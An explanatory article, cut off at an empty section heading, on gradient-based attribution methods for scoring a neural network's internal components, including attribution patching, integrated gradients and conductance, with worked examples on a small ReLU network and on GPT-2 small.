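# Gradient-based attribution of a neural network's prediction to its internal components

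## What it means to credit part of a network with a prediction

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network contributed to one of its outputs. A network computes its output through a long series of intermediate numbers. The methods score each part that produces these numbers using a gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if the part's own number changed slightly. Researchers use these quick estimates mainly to choose which parts to examine closely, because a language model has thousands of internal parts or more. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

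### One pass forward, one pass back

A component here is any internal part of the network that can receive a score, such as a single neuron, a filter, a layer's whole output, or a connection. Its activation is the number (or vector of numbers) it outputs for a given input. As an example, we use a network with two inputs and four neurons in two layers. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

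- First layer: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Second layer: g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂)
- Output: M = 4g₁ − g₂

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the first layer gives 3 and 1, the second gives 2 and 5, and M is 3. This computation from input to output is called a forward pass. M is the output score, the number we want to explain. A real network outputs many numbers, so we have to choose which one to explain. For example, an image classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of "dog" can rise only because the score for "cat" fell, which is a reason to prefer the raw score.

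The backward pass starts from M and works towards the inputs. The formula for M gives a gradient of 4 at g₁ and −1 at g₂. Neuron h₁ affects M only through those two, so its gradient is the sum over both routes, 4 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 3. The same rule gives h₂ a gradient of 4 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −6. One more step gives −3 at x₁ and 9 at x₂. Each step reuses the gradients from the layer after it, so one backward pass to the inputs also computes the gradient at every neuron in between.

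Computing the gradient also takes little computation. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of methods for computing derivatives, the gradient of a single output typically takes two to three times as many operations as the function itself, and always less than six times as many. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the "cheap gradient principle". The bound does not depend on how many quantities one differentiates with respect to. In the survey's test on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation of the formula, while nudging the variables numerically took almost 29 times as long. The backward method uses more memory, since it needs the intermediate values that the forward pass produced.

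The gradient does not give the effect of a large change. Setting h₁ to zero lowers M by 5, from 3 to −2, whereas multiplying its gradient of 3 by its activation of 3 gives an estimated fall of 9. The estimate is too large because the sum inside g₁ turns negative as h₁ decreases, and the ReLU then outputs zero. For h₂ the same method is exact, and setting it to zero raises M by 6. The two gradients alone don't show which estimate is accurate.

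### From pixels to internal parts

Early uses of gradients for explanation concerned inputs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would measure its influence. A deep network is far more complicated, but near any particular image, a weighted sum can approximate the score, and its weights are the gradient. They computed the gradient of the class score at each pixel in one backward pass, took its absolute value, and kept the largest value among the pixel's colour channels. The resulting map tended to highlight the object well enough to locate it roughly, without any training on object positions.

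A pixel map does not show how the network got from the pixels to the answer. Scores for internal components address this, but a neuron, unlike a pixel, usually has no obvious meaning, so nobody can judge its score by eye. Its activation alone is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, yet it may push the output score up or down depending on the weights that follow. In the small network above, for example, h₂ is active and lowers M.

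### The parts of a transformer

Many of the components that researchers now score are in transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as adding its output to a running sum, the residual stream, at each token position. At any depth, this sum equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers added.

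The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. Each head computes a matching score for each position and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. This gives positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of vectors from those positions. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It contains ordinary neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next.

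GPT-2 small, the language model used in many experiments on this subject, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. The heads in a layer all add to the same sum, so the output score has the same gradient at each head's output. Their attribution scores can therefore differ only because of what each head added, which is one reason most methods multiply the gradient by another quantity.

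### Measuring a contribution directly

Gradients are a shortcut for estimating what a component does. The direct method is to change the component's activation and run the network again. If a is the activation in the run being modified and d is the replacement minus a, the true effect of the change is M(a+d) − M(a), where M is the output score as a function of the activation. When the effect is negative, the original activation was supporting the output score.

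The credit assigned to an input or activation depends on what replaces it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to how people blame something for an outcome, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A baseline is the input or activation that stands for this absence, such as a black image.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or with an average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that using zero gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because zero is an arbitrary value for a component whose activation is normally near some other value, which later components may depend on as a constant. It used averages over a reference set of sentences instead. Averaging removes information that varies across the set, such as which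 name a head is passing on, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with one from a run of the same network on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". One runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" to "Paris". Since the two prompts differ only in the landmark, patching a component that responds to the grammar or language of the sentence has no effect. Using activations saved from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out the components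 that handle language.

Such a pair is usually called the clean input, which elicits the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input, which is altered so that it does not. Patching can go in either direction, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that is active only if A and B both are. Putting the clean activation of A into the corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but putting the corrupted activation of A into the clean run breaks it. If either A or B suffices for C, the pattern reverses. Wang and colleagues found an example of this second case in GPT-2 small, where ablating the heads that normally do a job causes "backup" heads to take over, which makes the ablated heads look less important than they are. A direct measurement therefore gives the exact effect of one change in one run, but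 judging a component's importance in a looser sense still requires interpretation.

### Two recurring tasks

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a task from Wang and colleagues. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The output score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task, possibly because it used a stricter count, since Wang and colleagues compared only the two names.

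One can corrupt the sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary". The correct answer becomes "John" and almost everything else stays the same, so patching finds the components that track which name is the indirect object. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones leaves no repeated name in the corrupted sentence, so patching also finds the components that detect the repetition.

The other task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a sensible continuation is any two digits above 32. The output score is the total probability of the years above 32 minus the total probability of the rest, so it runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences with varying nouns and years. The corrupted input replaces the starting year with 1701. If a component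 that normally favours years after 32 is given its activation from the corrupted run, it will favour years after 01 instead, and some probability will move to wrong answers. Using a variant of patching that isolates each component's direct influence on the logits, Hanna and colleagues found that the last four MLPs and one attention head mattered most.

Experimenters often rescale the result so that they can compare prompts. In a study of how language models count characters, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) patches clean activations into the corrupted run and divides the recovered part of the output score by the whole gap:

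(M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the corruption method could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

The practical problem with all these measurements is that each component needs its own forward pass. Testing every head and MLP in GPT-2 small takes 156 modified runs for each pair of sentences, and many times more if one separates the token positions or tests single neurons. Hanna and colleagues cut their dataset from 10,000 sentences to 490 for the search to reduce computation, but a single sweep would still take about 76,000 modified runs. Image researchers met the same problem earlier. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler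 and Fergus covered one part of an image at a time and recorded the change in the classifier's output. Bau notes in *Salience Maps* (2024) that this takes hundreds of runs for one image.

### Three choices, and a case where the gradient is zero

A gradient method estimates the contributions of all components at once instead of testing them one at a time. Methods differ in where they take the gradient, what they multiply it by, if anything, and what they combine the results across. The pixel maps of Simonyan and colleagues use the unmultiplied gradient at the actual image and combine results only across colour channels. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, multiplies the gradient from one run by the change in activation between that run and another. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Other methods combine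 results across image positions, layers, or a whole set of inputs.

An example from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows why it matters where the gradient is taken. The input is x = 1, a hidden unit computes y = 2x, and the output is z = min(y, 1), so y = 2 and z = 1. (Their paper prints max(y, 1), but the behaviour it describes requires the minimum.) At the baseline, x = 0, both y and z are 0.

Setting y to 0 changes z from 1 to 0. With a = 2 and d = −2, the true effect is therefore −1, the entire output, as expected when y is the only route from x to z. But the gradient of z at y = 2 is zero, because z equals 1 whether y is 1.99 or 2.01. This is saturation, where the output depends on a component but is flat around the component's current value. An ordinary ReLU network can produce it, because min(y, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − y). Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to make the same point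 about inputs. Multiplying the zero gradient by the activation, or by any change in it, still gives zero. To give y any credit, a method must take at least some of its gradients where y is below 1.

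## Multiplying one gradient by a change in activation

The attribution scores that require the least compute use one gradient per component, taken at the activation the component had in the run. This gradient measures how sensitive the output score is to the component. Multiplying it by a change in activation estimates how much that change would affect the output score, which is closer to what people usually mean by a contribution.

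### What the gradient alone measures

The raw gradient at a component is the slope of the output score M with respect to the component's activation a, with the input, the weights and the rest of the component's layer held fixed. If the activation is a vector, the gradient is a vector with one slope per entry. In the four-neuron network described earlier, with inputs of 2 and 1, the raw gradient is 3 at h₁ and −6 at h₂.

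A gradient is a poor measure of contribution. A neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the output in that run, but its gradient can be large. The size of a gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we halve the output of h₁ and double the weight the next layer gives it, the network computes the same function, but the gradient at h₁ rises from 3 to 6.

Even the sign of the gradient can be misleading about a unit's effect on the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a unit that outputs the negative of its input, followed by a step that passes this value on unchanged. With an input of 1, the unit outputs −1 and so does the network. The unit has lowered the output by 1, but the gradient at the unit is +1 because raising its activation would raise the output.

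### A straight-line estimate of the effect

The true effect of changing an activation from a to a + d is M(a+d) − M(a). A Taylor expansion writes a function near a point as its value there, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus a remainder. Applied to M, it gives

M(a+d) = M(a) + gradient · d + remainder

If we drop the remainder and subtract M(a) from both sides, we get the estimate behind all the scores in this family:

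M(a+d) − M(a) ≈ gradient · d

For vectors, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this formula to define attribution patching, the best-known method in the family.

The estimate treats M as a straight line through its current value. A network of ReLU neurons consists of straight pieces, so the estimate is exact until the change pushes some later neuron across the point where it switches on or off. The neuron h₁, which has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 3, shows this:

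| New value of h₁ | d | Gradient × d | True change in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 | +6 | +6 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −9 | −5 |

The estimate fails only in the last row, where g₁ has switched off. Once h₁ is below 1, it affects M only through g₂, and the slope is −1 instead of 3. Lowering h₁ from 1 to 0 therefore raises M by 1, while the linear estimate falls by another 3.

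### Gradient times activation

If the replacement is zero, then d = −a and the estimated effect is −(gradient · a). Most papers drop the minus sign and report gradient times activation, which estimates M(a) − M(0), or how much the component adds compared with being absent. In the small network, the scores are 9 for h₁, −6 for h₂, 8 for g₁ and −5 for g₂. Unlike the raw gradient, this product does not depend on the activation's scale. If we halve a neuron's activation and double the weights applied to it, the gradient doubles and the product stays the same.

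Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well several scores predict the effect of removing filters from an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a score ranked highest, removed each in turn, and recorded the drop in the class score. The measured drops had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.487 with a gradient averaged over several inputs but not multiplied by anything, and 0.07 with the activation alone. The researchers caution that the test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step.

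We might also want a layer's scores to add up to the output score minus its value at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the small network, M is 3, and the scores add up to 9 − 6 = 3 in the first layer and 8 − 5 = 3 in the second. The sums are correct because the network adds no constants (biases) before its ReLUs, so doubling every activation in a layer doubles M. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says that the corresponding product for inputs, gradient times input, is complete only if the function is linear, which is slightly too strict because this network is not linear. Most real networks do have biases, and then the sum is usually wrong. Individual scores can also be wrong when the sum is correct. For example, h₁ gets a score of 9, although removing it lowers M by only 5.

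### The same product in pruning

Researchers used this product for pruning before it became common in interpretability. Pruning means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster, and the aim is to do so while changing the loss as little as possible. The loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises, therefore takes the place of M.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) pruned feature maps, the grids of activations that filters produce across an image. One of their networks, VGG-16, has 4,224 feature maps, and measuring the exact effect of deleting each one requires running the network on the training examples again without it. They instead estimated the effect with the Taylor expansion, which gives the absolute value of gradient times activation. They ignored the remainder, mainly because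 it requires a lot of computation, and partly because they expected the second-order term to be small in ReLU networks.

They then compared this criterion with exact deletion on five combinations of network and dataset. The rank correlation between the two was 0.58 to 0.81 within a layer but only 0.02 to 0.37 across all layers, because the scale of the scores varied with depth. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer raised the correlation across layers to between 0.55 and 0.78. On ImageNet, the largest dataset, an older criterion based on second derivatives did better across layers, with 0.72 against 0.55. So the product is a reasonable guide to which feature maps matter within a layer, but the scores had to be normalized for comparisons between layers.

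Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, reached the same product for attention heads by a different route. They multiplied the output A of each head by a mask ξ, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 if one removes the head. The derivative of the loss with respect to ξ measures what happens if the head's output shrinks slightly. By the chain rule, this derivative at ξ = 1 is

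∂L/∂ξ = A · ∂L/∂A

which is activation times gradient. Their importance score for a head is the average of the absolute value of this quantity over many inputs. They point out that it is equivalent to the criterion of Molchanov and colleagues.

The mask can be generalized to replacements other than zero. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives each component a switch t and sets its activation to a + t·d. As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves from its original value a to its replacement a + d. The derivative with respect to t at t = 0 is gradient · d. The mask on a head is the special case d = −a, with ξ = 1 − t, so its derivative has the opposite sign. Mask gradients and gradient times difference are therefore the same quantity up to sign.

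Michel and colleagues tested their score by removing heads in order of increasing importance, a tenth of them at a time. Without a noticeable loss of performance, they could remove about 20% of the heads of an English-to-French translation model and about 40% of those of BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. Ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone gave worse results than the gradient score, possibly because the measurements were noisy. In one part of the translation model, only 8 of the 96 heads had a statistically significant effect on translation quality when removed, so much of the measured ordering there may have been due to chance.

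The score is still in use. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, a 2022 study of a 66-billion-parameter language model, computed it for all heads with one forward and one backward pass over the data. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines the score with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention, because two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores.

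### Absolute values before or after averaging

Researchers usually average scores over many inputs, and it matters whether they take absolute values before or after the averaging. Here are three components with made-up scores on two inputs:

| Component | Input 1 | Input 2 | Mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
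| C | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Component A ranks last if we take the absolute value after averaging, but first if we take it before. Only the plain mean shows that B raises the output score and C lowers it. Taking absolute values first also prevents errors in the individual scores from canceling out, so a component whose scores are pure noise around zero still gets a positive average.

For pruning, there is a strong reason to take absolute values before averaging. Multiplying a head's output by ξ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by ξ, which training could already do. If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, slightly rescaling a head cannot reduce that loss, so the mean of ∂L/∂ξ over the training data is zero for every head, including the important ones. Molchanov and colleagues make the same point about feature maps. If the product is normally distributed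 with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its mean absolute value is about 0.8σ, so the score measures how much the product varies between examples. They also found that ignoring the sign helps even when the change in loss is measured exactly. Deleting the feature maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction preserved accuracy better than deleting those whose removal increased the loss least or even reduced it.

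This argument does not apply to an output score such as the difference between two names' logits, because training does not push its average slope to zero. Cancellation can be useful for such a score. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* reports that GPT-2 small has a constant preference of about 1 logit for "John" over "Mary", whatever the sentence. A component that adds such a preference gets a positive score when John is the right answer and a negative one when Mary is. These scores cancel in a signed average over a balanced set of sentences, whereas an average of absolute values counts the component as important.

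The order of summing and taking absolute values also matters within a single input. The dot product for a head sums over all the entries of its output, and its absolute value estimates the size of the effect of removing the whole head. Taking the absolute value of each entry before summing gives a number that does not estimate the effect of any removal. Descriptions of the method do not always make this order clear. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) defines its score as an average of absolute values over inputs, but describes the computation as the absolute value of a product summed over a whole batch. If the sum comes first, products from different inputs in the same batch can cancel, and the ranking of heads may depend on the batch size.

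### Attribution patching

Nanda's post, published in 2023 and based partly on work at the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution patching, which takes the change d from a matched pair of inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean input and save the activation of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save the activations again.
3. Do a backward pass from the output score of the corrupted run, which gives the gradient at every component.
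4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply the difference by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

The result estimates how much the output score would change if one patched the component's clean activation into the corrupted run. Computing this estimate for all components takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

We can try this on the small network with the clean input (2, 1), as before, and the corrupted input (2, −1). In the corrupted run, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3, g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 7, so M = −7, compared with 3 in the clean run. The table gives the estimates for patching clean activations into the corrupted run and, in the last two columns, for patching corrupted activations into the clean run.

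| Component | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Gradient in corrupted run | Estimate, clean into corrupted | Gradient in clean run | Estimate, corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| h₂ | 1 | 3 | −2 | +4 | −6 | −12 |
| g₁ | 2 | 0 | 4 | +8 | 4 | −8 |
| g₂ | 5 | 7 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |

All eight estimates equal the true effects found by changing each activation and recomputing M. For example, setting h₁ to 3 in the corrupted run gives g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 9, so M falls from −7 to −9.

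The estimates for g₁ and g₂ in the corrupted run add up to 10, the whole gap between the two runs, because M is a weighted sum of these two neurons. The estimates for h₁ and h₂ add up to only 2. Most of the gap comes from g₁ switching on, which requires h₁ to be larger than h₂, and substituting just one of their clean activations does not achieve this. Methods that assess one component at a time, including activation patching, cannot detect this kind of joint effect.

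The estimate for patching a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum of its estimates over token positions. Nanda uses this to split the estimate for any component into finer parts without running the network again. Estimates for components in different layers cannot be added this way, because the estimate for an early component already includes effects that pass through later ones.

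### Two directions, two questions

The gradient must come from the run being modified. To estimate the effect of putting corrupted activations into the clean run, one does the backward pass on the clean run and subtracts the clean activation from the corrupted one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) prints the formula with the subtraction in the wrong order, as the original activation minus the replacement, which reverses the sign of every score.

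Nanda describes patching clean activations into the corrupted run as a way to find components sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the opposite direction as a way to find components necessary for it. In the table, placing the clean activation of h₁ in the corrupted run lowers M by 2, which makes h₁ appear to work against the clean answer. But replacing it in the clean run lowers M by 6, so the clean answer depends on it. Both numbers are correct because h₁ has different effects in the two runs. In the clean run, g₁ is on and h₁ contributes to it. In the corrupted run, g₁ is off, so h₁ affects M only through g₂, which lowers M.

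Nanda also proposes a variant that needs no corrupted input. It multiplies each attention weight, the share that a head gives to a token position, by its gradient in the clean run. This is again gradient times activation, and it approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero. On indirect object identification, it picked out many of the heads already known to matter. But it also gives credit to heads with more general functions, such as recognising that the next word should be a name. A matched pair of inputs would have controlled for these functions.

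The change in activation can also be the difference between two networks. *Weight Patching* (2026) runs a base model and a further-trained version of it on the same input, and multiplies the gradient in the base model by the difference between the two models' activations. The scores estimate which components account for the change in behaviour that the extra training caused.

### Where the estimate worked in GPT-2 small

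Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching's estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads, for quantities inside heads (such as attention weights), and for the outputs of all attention and MLP layers except the first MLP. They were poor for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream at a position.

He expects the estimate to work best for changes that are small relative to the rest of the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum of many terms, and a head adds only one of them, so patching a head changes the sum only a little. Patching the residual stream itself replaces the whole sum.

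LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream vector to a fixed length before each layer reads it, makes large replacements especially difficult. (LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which we ignore here.) For example, a residual stream with two entries, (3, 4), has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If M is the first entry of the result, 0.6, then the gradient of M with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096).

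- Adding (0.4, −0.3), a small change, raises M by 0.077. The estimate is 0.08.
- Replacing the vector with (4, −3), a large change, raises M by 0.2. The estimate is 0.8.

The estimate for the small change is almost exactly right, and the estimate for the large one is too big by a factor of four. Nanda had expected good estimates for the residual stream near the last layer, where little computation remains, and was surprised that LayerNorm made them inaccurate there too.

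He explains the first MLP differently. In GPT-2 small, it seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, the table that assigns a vector to each token. A token is either "John" or "Mary", so there is little reason to expect the network to behave sensibly, let alone linearly, at points between the two.

Activation patching can miss an important head if backup heads compensate for it. Nanda suggests that the linear approximation will probably still flag such a head, because it does not capture the compensation fully enough for the effects to cancel. However, the size and even the sign of the score may be wrong.

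This evidence comes from one small model and one task, and Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses. He recommends checking the highest-scoring components with real activation patching. This can identify unimportant components that scored high, but important components that scored near zero are never checked. Zhang and Wang describe the same two-step procedure as current practice. A method that is accurate on one model may also be less accurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that the agreement between the two kinds of patching varied among models that control robots.

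### Two functions that defeat a single gradient

Two simple functions show how far off the estimate can be. The first is the saturated unit described earlier, min(y, 1) at y = 2. Its gradient times activation is 0, although setting y to zero lowers the output by 1. This is the dangerous kind of error for anyone who uses the scores as a first filter, because they would discard y even though it affects the output.

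The second function produces the opposite error. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider an output of max(y − 1, 0), which is zero until y exceeds 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. With y = 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the true contribution. The product includes the first 1.0 of the activation, which brings y up to the threshold without adding to the output. (The first version of their paper sets y just below 1, but there the gradient is zero and the score is correct. The error appears just above 1.)

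The score can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the output is 2 × max(y − 1, 0) − y, so that y also lowers the output through a second route. Raising y from 0 to 1.1 changes the output from 0 to 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.9. But the gradient at y = 1.1 is 2 − 1 = 1, so the score is 1 × 1.1 = +1.1.

Reversing the direction of patching does not solve the problem. For the first two functions, we can also start from y = 0 and patch in the larger value:

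| Output | Change in y | Gradient at the start | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(y, 1) | 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| min(y, 1) | 0 to 2 | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| max(y − 1, 0) | 1.1 to 0 | 1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| max(y − 1, 0) | 0 to 1.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

Each function gets too much credit in one direction and none in the other. Both bend at y = 1, and a gradient taken at either end of the change doesn't reflect the slope on the other side of the bend. Averaging gradients at points between the two ends would include both slopes.

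## Averaging gradients along a path from a baseline

The function min(y, 1) has a slope of 1 when y is below 1 and 0 when y is above 1. As y rises from 0 to 2, the average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the true effect, 1. For the other function, max(y − 1, 0), the slope is 1 for only the last eleventh of the way as y rises from 0 to 1.1. The average slope is therefore 1/11, and multiplying it by 1.1 gives the true effect, 0.1.

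### Integrated gradients for inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues built this average into a method for scoring inputs, integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. A number α gives the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

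The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in that input. In practice, one averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* shows how badly a single gradient can do on a real image. An image classifier assigned a probability of 0.999961 to the label "fireboat", but the products of gradient and pixel value added up to only 0.000046. When the researchers dimmed the image gradually to black, the probability hardly changed until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original. The gradient at the full image is therefore close to zero.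 (The output here is a probability, which cannot rise above 1. A raw class score has no such ceiling, though it can still saturate for other reasons.)

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all inputs add up to M(x) − M(x′). As α increases, each input changes at a rate of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so M changes at a rate equal to the sum of each input's gradient times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in M, and each input's term in the sum integrates to its score. If the computed scores do not add up to roughly M(x) − M(x′), the approximation uses too few points.

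The argument works for any smooth path between the two inputs, not only a straight one, and different paths can give different scores. Take M = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always smaller, so it receives the entire output of 1. If we instead change one input at a time and average over both orders, each input receives 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

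They nevertheless favored the straight line, arguing that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. They also cited a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which states that only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms that includes completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four other sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within some class of methods. The mathematical case for the method is therefore sound, but it depends on which axioms one accepts.

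### Internal influence

Researchers extended path averaging to hidden units in more than one way. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined the influence of a hidden unit y as its average gradient over a chosen distribution P of inputs:

influence of y = ∫ ∂M/∂y · P(x) dx

If P contains a single image, the score is the raw gradient. If P covers all images of a class, the score measures how sensitive the class score is to the unit across that class. P can also be the line of inputs between a baseline and the actual input. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this version, which they call internal influence, for comparison.

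The output score can also be a difference between two classes. When the score was "sports car" minus "convertible", Leino and colleagues found that the most influential feature map in one layer usually responded to the car's top.

The formula deliberately does not multiply by a change in activation, because one of Leino and colleagues' axioms is that if M is a weighted sum, the influence of each term should equal its weight. In the saturated example from earlier, y = 2x, z = min(y, 1) and x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of z with respect to y is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the internal influence of y is 0.5. This is better than the zero from a single gradient, but without the multiplication it falls short of the output's change of 1, all of which came through y.

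Internal influence also has the raw gradient's sign problem. For the unit that outputs the negative of its input, internal influence is +1, even though the output falls from 0 to −1.

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implements the same definition. By default, it averages a layer's gradients over 50 points between an all-zero input and the actual input. Its documentation describes the method as similar to integrated gradients with the layer as the input, but the code doesn't multiply by the change in activation, so users who want scores that add up to the output need a different function.

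### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a score called conductance, which measures how much of the integrated gradients of the inputs flows through a given hidden unit. By the chain rule, the gradient of M at an input is a sum over the units y₁, y₂, … of a hidden layer:

∂M/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂M/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ

Each term is the part of the gradient that passes through one unit. Conductance keeps the term for the unit of interest and treats it the way integrated gradients treats the whole gradient:

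Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

Conductance therefore satisfies completeness. If we add up the conductances of all units in the layer, the terms inside the integral combine into ∂M/∂xᵢ, which leaves the sum of the inputs' integrated gradients, M(x) − M(x′). This use of the chain rule requires every route from input to output to pass through the layer. The attention heads in one transformer layer do not meet this condition because the residual stream bypasses them, so their scores alone need not add up to the full difference.

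In the saturated example, ∂y/∂x is 2, so the integrand is 2 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. This gives y the correct conductance of 1. In the example with the reversed sign, y's conductance is −1, which is also correct.

The four-neuron network from earlier sections illustrates the benefits and limits of completeness. We take the corrupted input (2, −1) as the baseline and the clean input (2, 1) as the actual input, so M rises from −7 to 3. Along the line between them, h₁ rises steadily from 1 to 3 and h₂ falls from 3 to 1. Neuron g₁ switches on at the midpoint, which changes the gradient at h₁ from −1 to 3 and the gradient at h₂ from −2 to −6. The table shows the change in each activation multiplied by three different gradients.

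| Neuron | Gradient at the baseline | Gradient at the input | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| h₂ | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Sum | 2 | 18 | 10 |

Only the conductances add up to the actual change of 10. They divide a joint effect among the neurons that produced it, so the conductance of h₁ does not predict the effect of patching h₁, which lowers M by 2 in the corrupted run and by 6 in the clean run. The single gradients predict both changes exactly.

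### A sum that standard software can compute

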